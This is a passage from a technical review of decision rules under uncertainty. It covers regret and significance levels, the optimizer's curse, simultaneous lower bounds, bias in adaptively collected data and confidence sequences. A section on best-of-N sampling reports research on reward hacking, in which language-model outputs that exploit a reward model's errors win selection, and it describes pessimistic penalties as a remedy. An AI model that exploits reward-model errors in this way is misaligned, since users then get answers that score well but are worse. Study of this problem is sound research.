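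Suppose the estimated advantage of the new treatment is normally distributed with standard error σ, and the planner adopts the treatment if the estimate exceeds $t\sigma$. Here $t$ is the penalty multiplier. If the new treatment is worse by $h$ standard errors, the chance of adopting it is $\Phi(-h-t)$, where Φ is the normal distribution function. If it is better by $h$ standard errors, the chance of rejecting it is $\Phi(t-h)$. Multiplying each chance by the size of the loss and taking the worst case gives the two maximum regrets. The best $t$ makes them equal after weighting:

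$$K\max_{h>0}\,h\,\Phi(-h-t)=\max_{h>0}\,h\,\Phi(t-h).$$

For a 5% test, $t$ is 1.64. The maximum regret is about 0.008σ from harmful adoptions and 0.84σ from missed improvements, so $K$ is about 102. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reports this value and a value of about 970 for a 1% test. The other rows below come from the same equation.

| Weight on harmful adoption, $K$ | Penalty multiplier, $t$ | Failure probability, δ |
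|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 102 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 970 | 2.33 | 1% |

Some asymmetry may be reasonable, for example if a harmful treatment would be hard to withdraw. But a planner who thinks harmful adoptions are ten times as bad as missed improvements should use a level of about 20%, and very few people who use 5% would defend the weight of 102 that it implies. This correspondence between weights and levels assumes that the planner judges rules by worst-case regret, so a planner with definite beliefs about the new treatment could have other reasons for a strict test.

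Sample size doesn't affect the level, because the threshold is a fixed number of standard errors. A planner with a given $K$ uses the same δ for 100 patients as for 100,000.

### Minimizing maximum regret

A planner with $K=1$ subtracts nothing and picks the treatment with the better average. In the trial with 145 patients per treatment described earlier, this rule's maximum regret was a fifth of the conventional test's. Manski explains that the test's mistakes are both larger and more frequent in its worst case. The test does worst when the success rates differ by about 0.08, and it then chooses the wrong treatment about 60% of the time. Picking the better average does worst at a difference of about 0.03, where it errs about 35% of the time.

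Manski and Tetenov also calculate how many patients per treatment each rule needs to keep its maximum regret below a target.

| Maximum regret | Better average | 5% test | 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

A trial designed for high statistical power at one difference can still have higher regret at smaller ones. With 309 patients per treatment, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. Regret is about 0.02 at that difference but reaches a maximum of 0.034 at a smaller one, because the test misses smaller differences more often.

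These comparisons give both errors equal weight and assume groups of equal size. A planner who actually weighted harmful adoptions 102 times as heavily would prefer the test. When chance decides each patient's treatment, the groups can be unequal, and Opocher describes an exact rule that Stoye derived for this case. The rule subtracts one half from each treatment's success rate, multiplies the result by the number of patients who received that treatment, and picks the treatment with the larger product. If one treatment succeeds in 70% of 40 patients and the other in 66% of 60, the products are 8 and 9.6, so the rule picks the treatment with the lower success rate. Like the LCB rule, it can favour the option with more data, but it has no δ to set.

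A planner may also be able to postpone the decision. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), Epanomeritakis and Viviano add a third choice, paying for a follow-up study. The rule that minimizes maximum regret then adopts a policy if the evidence is positive enough, rejects it if the evidence is negative enough, and otherwise orders the study. The cost and precision of the follow-up determine the significance level. If more evidence is prohibitively expensive, the threshold falls to zero and the planner decides by the sign of the estimate.

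Epanomeritakis and Viviano suggest that researchers report the highest cost at which a follow-up study would be worthwhile. For a given precision, this figure rises with the p-value. For a given p-value, it is lower in more precise studies, where any effect still in doubt is smaller and a mistake does less harm. They calculate it for 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a rollout of $10 million. The median is about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000, so a few programmes account for most of the value of further research. A follow-up costing $500,000 would be worthwhile for only three of the programmes.

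### A failure probability that shrinks with the data

Proofs about expected regret often let δ fall as the data grow, as Xiao and colleagues do in their bound for rules between LCB and UCB. The reason is easy to see from the basic argument for LCB. With probability at least 1−δ, regret is at most twice the half-width of the best option's interval. Otherwise it could be as high as 1. With $k$ options and $n$ trials of the best one, this gives

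$$\text{expected regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2k/\delta)}{n}}+\delta.$$

If δ stays at 0.05, the right-hand side never falls below 0.05, however much data there is. With two options, the δ that minimizes it is about 0.032 for 100 trials, 0.0026 for 10,000 and 0.00023 for a million. Over that range, the penalty grows only from 3.1 to 4.4 times the largest possible standard error. For a million trials, the minimizing δ gives a bound of about 0.005, compared with 0.053 at δ = 0.05.

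This seems to contradict Tetenov's result that δ should stay the same as the sample grows, but the two calculations assign different amounts of regret to a failure. The proof assigns a full unit of regret whenever any interval misses the true value. In Tetenov's problem, the worst cases are treatments that differ by roughly one standard error, so the loss from choosing wrongly shrinks as the estimate becomes more precise. A shrinking δ makes sense if a failed bound causes a fixed amount of harm, such as a fatal accident. Otherwise it is mainly useful for the proof, because minimizing an upper bound on regret doesn't necessarily minimize regret.

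### Repeated decisions

Suppose a hospital makes 50 decisions, each on new data and each with δ = 0.05. If every bound fails exactly 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is 92%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the hospital can divide δ equally and use a failure probability of 0.001 for each decision, which makes a one-sided Hoeffding penalty 52% larger. If the number of decisions has no limit, it can use $\delta/(j(j+1))$ for the $j$th decision, because these probabilities add up to δ. The failure probability for the hundredth decision is then about five in a million, and its bound depends heavily on assumptions about the tails.

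Whether to divide δ depends on how the losses combine. If they add up, the hospital can apply the adoption bound to each decision separately. With $C=0.3$, the expected total extra loss over 50 decisions is at most 1.75, against a total default cost of 15. This is the same proportion as for one decision, so the hospital does not need to divide δ. If a single failure could close the hospital, it needs to control the chance of any failure across the 50 decisions, so dividing δ is appropriate.

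### When losses have no upper limit

The adoption bound relies on losses never exceeding 1. If a failure could produce a loss of 1,000, the same argument with $C=0.3$ and δ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 50 on the expected loss. If losses have no upper limit, no positive δ is small enough to bound the expected loss, because a guarantee that holds with probability 1−δ does not limit the losses in the remaining cases.

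A related problem appears in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023), which studies a criterion based on a quantile of performance instead of the average. This criterion counts the full loss from an error if the error is common enough and none of it otherwise, so in some settings a rule that sometimes chooses the wrong treatment can have a maximum regret of zero.

Andrews and Chen propose a different kind of certificate for such cases, based on e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose an analyst has an e-value $e_\theta$ for every possible state of the world θ. For each action, the analyst divides the loss in each world by that world's e-value and finds the largest result. The recommended action $\hat a$ is the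 one for which this largest result is smallest, and the certificate is

$$R=\max_\theta\frac{L(\hat a,\theta)}{e_\theta}.$$

In the true world θ*, the ratio $L(\hat a,\theta^*)/R$ can't exceed $e_{\theta^*}$, so the ratio's expected value is at most 1. Andrews and Chen prove a converse like the one for confidence sets. For any decision with this guarantee, some collection of e-values leads to a decision at least as good.

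A confidence set either includes a world or excludes it. With e-values, evidence against a world reduces its influence gradually, so a world in which the loss would be 1,000 continues to matter until the evidence against it is very strong.

The guarantee limits expected loss even when losses have no upper bound. Suppose losses are never negative and the decision maker adopts only if $R$ is at most a tenth of $C$. Adoptions then contribute at most $0.1C$ to the expected loss, and the default contributes at most $C$, so the total is at most $1.1C$. For every δ, the probability that the loss reaches $R/\delta$ is at most δ, so the loss reaches 20 times the certificate at most 5% of the time. However, such a strict threshold will often lead the decision maker to keep the default. E-values also still need a model of the data, so a disaster that the model leaves out has no effect on $R$.

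### Before and after seeing the data

A failure probability describes a procedure before the data arrive. An analyst could ignore the data and roll a twenty-sided die, certifying a loss of 0 if it shows 20 and a loss of 1 otherwise. This certificate is correct at least 95% of the time, but nobody should believe it once the die shows 20. Someone who applies the adoption rule mechanically with $C=0.3$ adopts the action exactly when the die shows 20. If the action's true loss is 1, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335, the largest value the adoption bound allows.

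The conflict also arises with serious methods. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* describes a regulator who publishes a rule for approving drugs and then, after seeing the trial data, wants to reject a drug that meets every condition. Opocher's review contains a more extreme case, again from Stoye. Suppose a trial records each patient's exact weight, and the planner assumes nothing about how the effect of treatment varies with weight. No future patient will weigh exactly the same as anyone in the trial. If neither treatment's effects are known in advance, the rule that minimizes maximum regret gives each patient the new treatment with probability one half, whatever the trial showed. A doctor who had seen the new treatment cure nearly everyone would want to prescribe it rather than choose at random.

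Worst-case rules have this problem because they have no natural version for use after the data arrive. A Bayesian updates one prior, and a planner who allows for every possible prior can update each of them. But if the data are possible in every state of the world, the result is again the set of all priors, as if there had been no data. A minimax rule usually agrees with what a Bayesian would do under one prior, called the least favourable prior, which depends on the decision problem and not on anyone's beliefs. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* suggests updating that prior with the actual data and checking whether the result is a reasonable view of the world. If it isn't, the guarantee made beforehand is a poor reason to follow the rule now.

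The paper's remedy is to plan with the later choice in mind. The planner needs beliefs about what data are likely to appear, but not a prior over states of the world. For each possible dataset, the planner uses whatever criterion will seem right once those data arrive, such as the worst case over a confidence set. The plan and the later choice therefore agree by construction. This does not determine δ, because a planner who always uses 95% sets and one who always uses 99% sets are both consistent in this sense.

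## Correcting for how many options were searched

The more options an analyst compares, the more the highest estimate tends to overstate that option's value, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In simple cases the size of the bias depends only on the number of options and their standard errors, so an analyst can calculate it and subtract it from the highest estimate.

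### How search inflates the highest estimate

Suppose $k$ options all have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard error $s$. An option picked in advance has an error that averages zero, but the option with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error. If $Z_i$ is the error of option $i$ divided by $s$, then all $k$ errors lie below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^k$. The average overestimate of the winner is therefore

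$$s\,E\big[\max_i Z_i\big]=s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and Φ the normal distribution function. The integral is never more than $\sqrt{2\log k}$, so it grows very slowly.

Lower bounds need a larger correction. For all $k$ one-sided bounds to hold together with probability 95%, the penalty multiplier $t$ must satisfy $\Phi(t)^k=0.95$.

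| Options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard errors | Multiplier for 95% bounds on all options | Chance that the winner's ordinary 95% bound fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.9 | nearly 100% |

With ten equally good options, the average overestimate is almost as large as the penalty in an ordinary 95% bound, and with 100 that bound is nearly always wrong. The multiplier is larger than the average overestimate because the guarantee must also hold when the largest error is bigger than usual.

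The count of options searched must include every option that could have been selected, even those the analyst left out of the final report. Checking one comparison repeatedly as data arrive is also a search, over time instead of over options.

The overestimate is worst when the true values are equal, since the winner's error can never exceed the largest of the $k$ errors. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. The average overestimate is 0.85 standard errors when the values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The best option wins 33%, 73% and 98% of the time at those spacings. Their 2006 article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

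### When the correction changes the choice

Subtracting the same correction from every option's estimate lowers the reported value but does not change which option is chosen. The number of options searched therefore affects the choice only if some estimates are more precise than others.

Option A has averaged 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05, and option B has averaged 0.62 with a standard error of 0.025, so B has the higher lower bound once the multiplier on the standard error exceeds 3.2. With normal errors and 95% coverage, the multiplier reaches 3.2 at about 75 options. Someone choosing by lower bound would therefore pick A if these were the only two options, but B if they were among 100 and the other 98 were clearly worse. The switch in the first section needed only five options because Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals.

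Correlated errors need a smaller correction. Suppose 100 estimates share a control group, which gives every pair of errors a correlation of 0.5. An error in the control group raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it doesn't change their ranking. The average overestimate drops from 2.5 to 1.8 standard errors. The multiplier for simultaneous bounds drops less, from 3.3 to about 3.0, because the shared error can still make every estimate too high. If all the errors were identical, picking the highest estimate would add no bias, and the ordinary multiplier of 1.6 would be enough.

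### Shrinking estimates towards a prior mean

Smith and Winkler's own remedy was Bayesian. It treats the true values as draws from a common distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation τ, and moves each estimate $\hat V_i$, with standard error $s_i$, towards that mean:

$$\tilde V_i=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(\hat V_i-m).$$

If the prior is right and the errors are normal, $\tilde V_i$ is the average true value of option $i$ given the data. This also holds for the option with the highest $\tilde V_i$, because the data alone determine which option that is. The expected disappointment is therefore zero, however many options were searched. The formula doesn't contain $k$, but a wider search turns up more extreme estimates, and the formula subtracts more from those.

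Shrinkage can change which option is chosen when the standard errors differ. With a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.05, A's estimate becomes 0.600 and B's becomes 0.596. If the prior standard deviation is 0.02, they become 0.528 and 0.547, so B has the higher estimate. The choice depends on how much true values vary between options, which is hard to estimate from the data on A and B.

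With many options, an analyst can estimate the prior from the options' own estimates. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the average of all the estimates as the prior mean, and the variation between them that remains after subtracting sampling error as the prior variance. With two options, this method can't change the choice, because both estimates move towards their midpoint without crossing it. Even with many options, it can undervalue one that really is exceptional. Shrinkage also corrects only the average, so a Bayesian who wanted a lower bound would use a low quantile of the posterior.

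### Policy Learning with Confidence

Simultaneous bounds need no prior. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, a paper they revised in October 2026, construct them for policies whose estimates are correlated and differ in precision. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each policy's value $\hat V_i$, its standard error $s_i$ and the correlations between the errors.
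2. Simulate many sets of normal errors with these correlations, each error having variance 1, and record the largest error in each set.
3. Use the 95th percentile of these maxima, $q$, as the penalty multiplier.
4. Choose the policy with the highest $\hat V_i-q s_i$, and report this number as its guaranteed value.

All the lower bounds hold if and only if no estimate is more than $q$ standard errors too high. The guarantee therefore covers whichever policy is chosen, without further correction for the choice. The guarantee is approximate in practice because it relies on the errors being close to normal.

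Chernozhukov and colleagues also compare the regret bound of this rule with that of choosing the highest estimate. Suppose one policy is best, and write $s_*$ for its standard error. With probability of about 90% or more, its estimate is at most 1.64 standard errors too low and no policy's estimate is more than $q$ standard errors too high. Consider a rule that uses a multiplier $t$ between 0 and $q$ and chooses policy $c$. The score of $c$ is at least as high as that of the best policy, so

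$$V_*-V_c\le(1.64+t)\,s_*+(q-t)\,s_c.$$

Choosing the highest estimate means $t=0$, so the bound includes the full term $q s_c$ for the chosen policy's imprecision. At $t=q$ that term disappears, as in the earlier bound for LCB.

In their main application, Chernozhukov and colleagues consider 14 US social programmes that researchers have evaluated in randomized trials, eight for adults over 25 and six for younger people. They measure a programme's value by the benefit to recipients for each dollar of net cost to the government. The planner may divide a budget among the programmes in any proportions.

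The budget can be divided in infinitely many ways, but the multiplier stays finite because the error of every division depends only on the errors of eight (or six) estimates. The multiplier is about 3.2 for the adult programmes and 2.9 for the others. A planner who had to put the whole budget into one of the eight adult programmes would need a multiplier of only 2.5.

| Recipients | Rule | Allocation | Estimated benefit per dollar | Lower bound |
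|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | Highest estimate | All to wrap-around employment services | 1.39 | −2.14 |
| Over 25 | Highest lower bound | 97% to Medicaid for single adults, most of the rest to job training | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | Highest estimate | All to Head Start, a preschool programme | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| 25 and under | Highest lower bound | 51% to Head Start, 49% to a Wisconsin college grant | 1.64 | 0.76 |

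For adults, the exact multiplier hardly matters, because a planner limited to one programme would choose Medicaid at any multiplier above about 0.6. An ordinary 95% bound would therefore lead to the same choice. The wrap-around services have a standard error of 1.11, compared with 0.04 for Medicaid. If Medicaid is the best programme, the regret bound is about 0.2 when choosing by the highest lower bound and 3.6 when choosing by the highest estimate.

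The choice is harder for the younger group, where both leading programmes have imprecise estimates. Because the errors in those estimates are independent and partly cancel, dividing the budget between the two programmes raises the guarantee by 0.28 and lowers the estimated benefit by 0.20 per dollar. A planner who wants the highest expected benefit and has no other information should still put everything into Head Start.

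These bounds account only for sampling error. Chernozhukov and colleagues keep the original studies' assumptions fixed and note that other ways of forecasting lifetime earnings have produced higher values for early childhood education.

They also run simulations based on three field experiments, treating the estimated values as true. The table shows regret as a percentage of the best policy's value, over 10,000 simulated datasets.

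| Outcome | Policies | Highest estimate: mean regret | Highest lower bound: mean regret | Highest estimate: 95th percentile | Highest lower bound: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations | 75 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 32.1 | 12.8 |
| Vaccinations per dollar | 75 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Spending on preventive health | 625 | 15.9 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Days worked | 81 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

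The lower bound rule reduces the largest regrets in three of the four simulations. It does badly in the simulation of health spending, where the best policy also has the least precise estimate and so receives the largest penalty.

A precise estimate of a slightly worse policy is also useful for judging what the best policy could achieve, because any policy's lower bound is a valid lower bound on the best policy's value. Ponomarev and Semenova (2024), in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning*, construct an example in which outcomes vary much more without treatment than with it. Treating everyone is slightly worse than the best rule, but its value is so much easier to estimate that it gives a higher bound. Such a bound can show that a programme is worth developing, but it doesn't guarantee the value of the policy a planner eventually selects.

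### Valuing the winner after choosing it

An analyst may want to keep the option with the highest estimate and only correct the value reported for it. The simplest way is sample splitting, which uses half of the data to choose the option and the other half to estimate its value. Errors in the first half can't inflate the second estimate, although splitting doesn't remove bias that both halves share. In cross-fitting, the halves also swap roles and the analyst averages the two results. If the halves select different options, the average doesn't describe the value of either option.

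Bootstrap corrections use all the data both to choose the best option and to estimate its value. The analyst draws many new datasets from the original records, finds the winner in each, and measures how far that winner's average exceeds its average in the original data. The mean of these differences estimates the bias. Berman and colleagues explain that the standard version is unreliable when the leading options are tied, which is also when the bias is largest. Modified versions work in large samples, but their results depend on settings such as the size of each new dataset.

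Another approach, from "Inference on Winners" (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024), corrects the winning estimate by conditioning on the fact that it won. The winning estimate must be higher than the runner-up's, so with independent normal errors it follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's estimate. The corrected value is the true value at which the observed estimate would be the median of this cut-off distribution. Using other quantiles in place of the median gives confidence limits.

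A's average of 0.70 is 1.6 standard errors above B's 0.62, and the correction lowers it only to about 0.696. If B had averaged 0.69, the correction would have lowered A's average to about 0.535. When the win is narrow, it is weak evidence about the winner's value, and the confidence interval can even be infinitely long. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also propose a hybrid that keeps the true value within a simultaneous interval. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid was more stable than the bootstrap methods, but its intervals were wider than necessary.

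### Less bias, worse decisions

Berman and colleagues' main finding is that a method can improve the estimate of the winner's value but worsen the decision. Suppose a company will replace its website only if a test shows that the new version is better. If the new version is truly better by 2.5 standard errors, a one-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting this. Using only half the data to value the new version removes the selection bias, but it also increases the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which lowers the company's chance of adopting the better version to 55%.

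Splitting also makes the initial choice less accurate. If A really is better than B by 0.08, choosing the option with the higher average has an expected regret of about 0.006 when all the trials are used, and about 0.012 when only half the trials of each option are used.

Berman and colleagues compare the methods in simulations with two to four options, and in others that match data from Optimizely, a platform for website experiments. Cross-fitting had the least bias when options were equal or nearly equal, and the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. No method was best for every purpose, but choosing the option with the highest average gave the lowest regret in every simulation, including those based on Optimizely, which had two to ten versions.

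This finding is compatible with the case for Policy Learning with Confidence because each option in these simulations has the same number of trials. The standard errors are therefore nearly equal, and choosing the highest lower bound would usually give the same option as choosing the highest average. The finding is evidence against discarding data or adding noise before choosing, but it doesn't show how well penalties work when some options have much less data than others.

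### Choosing from a continuous range

Many decisions have infinitely many options. An investor who divides money among 40 assets can choose any proportions, and similar portfolios have almost identical errors, so counting the options doesn't help. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) derive a correction for such problems. It generalizes Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models.

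To see where the bias comes from, suppose we choose a number $x$ to be close to future observations, and the loss is the squared distance. The best choice for the $n$ observations in the data is their average. If each observation has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss of this choice is $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$ on the old data and $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$ on new data. The old data make the choice look better by $2\sigma^2/n$ on average, because each old observation shifted the average towards itself.

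The Optimizer's Information Criterion (OIC) measures this pull for each observation and corrects for the total effect:

$$\text{corrected cost}=\frac1n\sum_i h_i-\frac1{n^2}\sum_i g_i^\top I_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is the cost of the decision on observation $i$. The influence $I_i$ measures how much that observation shifts the fitted parameters, and $g_i$ measures how changes in those parameters affect $h_i$. In the example, $I_i$ is the observation minus $x$ and $g_i$ is $-2$ times that difference, so the formula adds $2\hat\sigma^2/n$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance in the data. With $D$ such numbers to choose, the correction is about $D$ times as large, so it depends on the number of dimensions rather than the number of options.

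Iyengar and colleagues use OIC to set the degree of pessimism in a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations. Each portfolio minimizes the cost under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, and they compare sets of different radii. The uncorrected average understated the true cost, and cross-validation with five splits overstated it. OIC followed the true cost closely enough to identify the best radius.

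Leave-one-out cross-validation gave similar results, but it solves the optimization problem again for each observation, whereas OIC solves it once. However, OIC requires formulas for the cost and the decision rule. It also removes only the average bias, so the corrected cost is not a bound that holds with a stated probability.

### Searching among language-model outputs

Language models have made it easy to search very many options. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes $N$ answers to the same question, and a reward model, a network trained to predict answer quality, scores each one. The user sees the answer with the highest score. If 512 answers were equally good and their scores had independent normal errors, the highest score would be about 3.0 standard errors too high on average.

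The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain why searching more widely can lead to worse answers. If quality and errors are independent and both normal, answers with higher scores are still better on average, so the true quality of the selected answer keeps rising with $N$, though more slowly than its score. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as being much larger on unusual answers.

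Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observe such a fall with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. As $N$ grows, accuracy rises to 79.3% and then drops to 71.5% at $N=512$. This is a form of reward hacking, where optimizing an imperfect score favors answers that exploit its errors.

Their remedy is a pessimistic score, $\hat r-\lambda\alpha$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and α measures uncertainty about a particular answer. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and α is this network's squared error, which is larger on unusual answers. They train the network only on GSM8K and test the method on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at $N=512$.

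| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helps on all three benchmarks, but on two of them it works best without the reward model, when it simply selects the most typical answer. Similarly, choosing the most-tried option can beat comparing averages when past choices were good. These results support pessimism about unusual answers, but also show that this reward model was a poor guide outside GSM8K.

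The penalty also has no failure probability. Yu and colleagues put α and the reward on a common scale and tried several weights. On GSM8K, accuracy at $N=512$ was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 on the penalty, 81.0% with 0.8 and 79.8% with the penalty alone. They prove that a pessimistic score beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear model, by a margin that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$. The proof needs strong assumptions and doesn't show what weight to use with a real reward model.

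Other methods limit the search. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes one that keeps the selected answers close to the language model's normal output distribution. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it restricts all unusual answers, including good ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold, the amount of selection beyond which true quality starts to fall, and proposes tuning $N$ to stay near it. Some problems have no such threshold, because true quality can rise throughout or fall from the start as $N$ grows.

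The same idea applies when developers train a model on the reward instead of only selecting among its answers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) find that answers that exploit the reward model lie far from ordinary ones in its internal representation. They penalize this distance during training and prove that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective.

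Whether best-of-N needs correcting also depends on the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-N is optimal, up to constant factors, for maximizing how often the chosen answer beats one from a reference model. It is not optimal for maximizing expected reward. A win rate doesn't measure the size of each loss, so a disastrous answer counts the same as one slightly worse than the reference model's.

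## Data collected adaptively

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of trials doesn't depend on the rewards. This assumption fails when an analyst stops because the results look good, or when an algorithm uses earlier rewards to choose what to try next. In either case, option A's lower bound of 0.564 loses its guarantee.

### Stopping at a good moment

Suppose the noise is normal and an analyst recalculates the usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, after every observation. The chance that at least one interval has missed the true value is about 19% after 10 observations, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

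This chance eventually reaches 100% for any fixed multiplier, and a larger multiplier only delays it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average's distance from the true value, measured in standard errors, keeps returning to about $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows. That expression grows without limit but extremely slowly, passing 1.96 at roughly 900 observations and 3 at roughly $10^{39}$. A bound that holds at every sample size therefore needs a multiplier that grows with $n$, but the multiplier need not be very large.

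Stopping on good results also biases the average upward. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, consider someone who tries an option until its first success and then reports the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the reported rate averages 69%, because an early success ends the trials before failures can offset it.

### Why a bandit algorithm's averages are biased

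When an algorithm uses earlier results to choose what to try next, the average it records for each option is usually biased downwards. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and an algorithm tries it once, drops it after a failure, and tries it once more after a success. The option's average is then 0 in half of all cases, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, so its expected value is 0.375 instead of 0.5. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that an option with a lucky start is tried more often, which brings its average back towards the truth, while an option with an unlucky start is dropped before later trials can correct its low average.

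Shin and colleagues give a formula for the bias. If $N_i$ is the number of trials of option $i$ when data collection ends, then

$$E[\hat\mu_i]-\mu_i=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu_i,N_i)}{E[N_i]}.$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, which gives a bias of −0.125. The bias is negative when good results lead to more trials, as under a UCB rule that runs for a fixed number of rounds. It is positive when good results end the trials. In some algorithms, good results have both effects. One is lil'UCB, a method for finding the best option, and Shin and colleagues prove that its estimate for the option it reports is too high on average.

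Adaptive data can be pictured as a table with one column per option, listing in advance every reward that option would ever give. The algorithm only decides how far down each column to read. This suggests using a bound that holds at every row of a column, since such a bound holds wherever the algorithm stops.

### Building a confidence sequence

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that simultaneously contain the true value with probability at least 1−δ. For ordinary intervals, this probability holds only at each sample size separately. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the stronger guarantee holds however the sample size to report is chosen, even if someone looks back over the whole record and picks the most favorable interval.

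*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes a general recipe, which applies to Hoeffding's inequality as follows.

1. For each candidate value $m$, start a score at 1. After each reward $X$, multiply the score by $\exp(\lambda(X-m)-\lambda^2/8)$ for some fixed positive λ. Hoeffding proved that if the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $m$ is their true mean, this factor averages at most 1.
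2. The score for the true value is therefore never negative and never expected to rise. Mathematicians call such a process a nonnegative supermartingale, or a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current one.
3. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that such a score ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and quits on reaching 1/δ. If this happened with probability above δ, the gambler's expected wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse.
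4. Discard every candidate whose score has reached 1/δ. The true value survives forever with probability at least 1−δ.

After $t$ trials, the surviving candidates are those above

$$\hat\mu_t-\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}-\frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

With $\lambda=\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)/n}$, the penalty at $t=n$ equals Hoeffding's one-sided penalty, so the extra protection doesn't loosen the bound at the planned sample size. At any other sample size, the penalty is larger than Hoeffding's. For example, a bound planned for 100 trials at δ = 0.05 has a penalty of 0.062 after 10,000 trials, compared with 0.012 for Hoeffding's. The penalty never falls below λ/8.

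Averaging the scores over many values of λ solves this, since an average of fair games is still fair. If the weights on λ follow a normal distribution, the result has a closed form. For rewards between 0 and 1, the two-sided half-width from Howard and colleagues is

$$b_t=\frac{1}{2t}\sqrt{(t+r)\log\frac{t+r}{\delta^2 r}}.$$

The analyst must choose $r$ before seeing the data. At δ = 0.05, the multiplier at a given sample size is smallest when $r$ is about 0.12 times that size. The table uses $r=12.2$, which minimizes the multiplier at 100 trials.

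| Trials | Fixed-sample half-width (Hoeffding) | Confidence sequence half-width | Penalty multiplier of the sequence | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.430 | 0.605 | 3.8 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 3.0 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.051 | 3.2 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0178 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 | 4.2 | 53% |

The multiplier is in units of the largest possible standard error, and Hoeffding's is always 2.7. The ordinary normal interval has a multiplier of 1.96, and the sequence is 55% wider than that interval at 100 trials and 82% wider at 10,000. Howard and colleagues also derive a bound whose multiplier grows only like $\sqrt{\log\log t}$, the slowest rate possible. But its multiplier is about 4.0 at 100 trials, and it becomes narrower than the sequence only after several million.

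At δ = 0.05, these intervals lower A's bound from 0.564 to 0.548 and B's from 0.552 to 0.542, so the LCB rule still picks A. If we retune $r$ for 100 trials at each δ, the choice switches to B at δ ≈ 0.024 instead of 0.012. The earlier proof that LCB's regret is at most twice the half-width of the best option's interval requires only that every interval contains its true value, so with confidence sequences the regret bound applies whenever the analyst decides to stop.

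### Betting against candidate values

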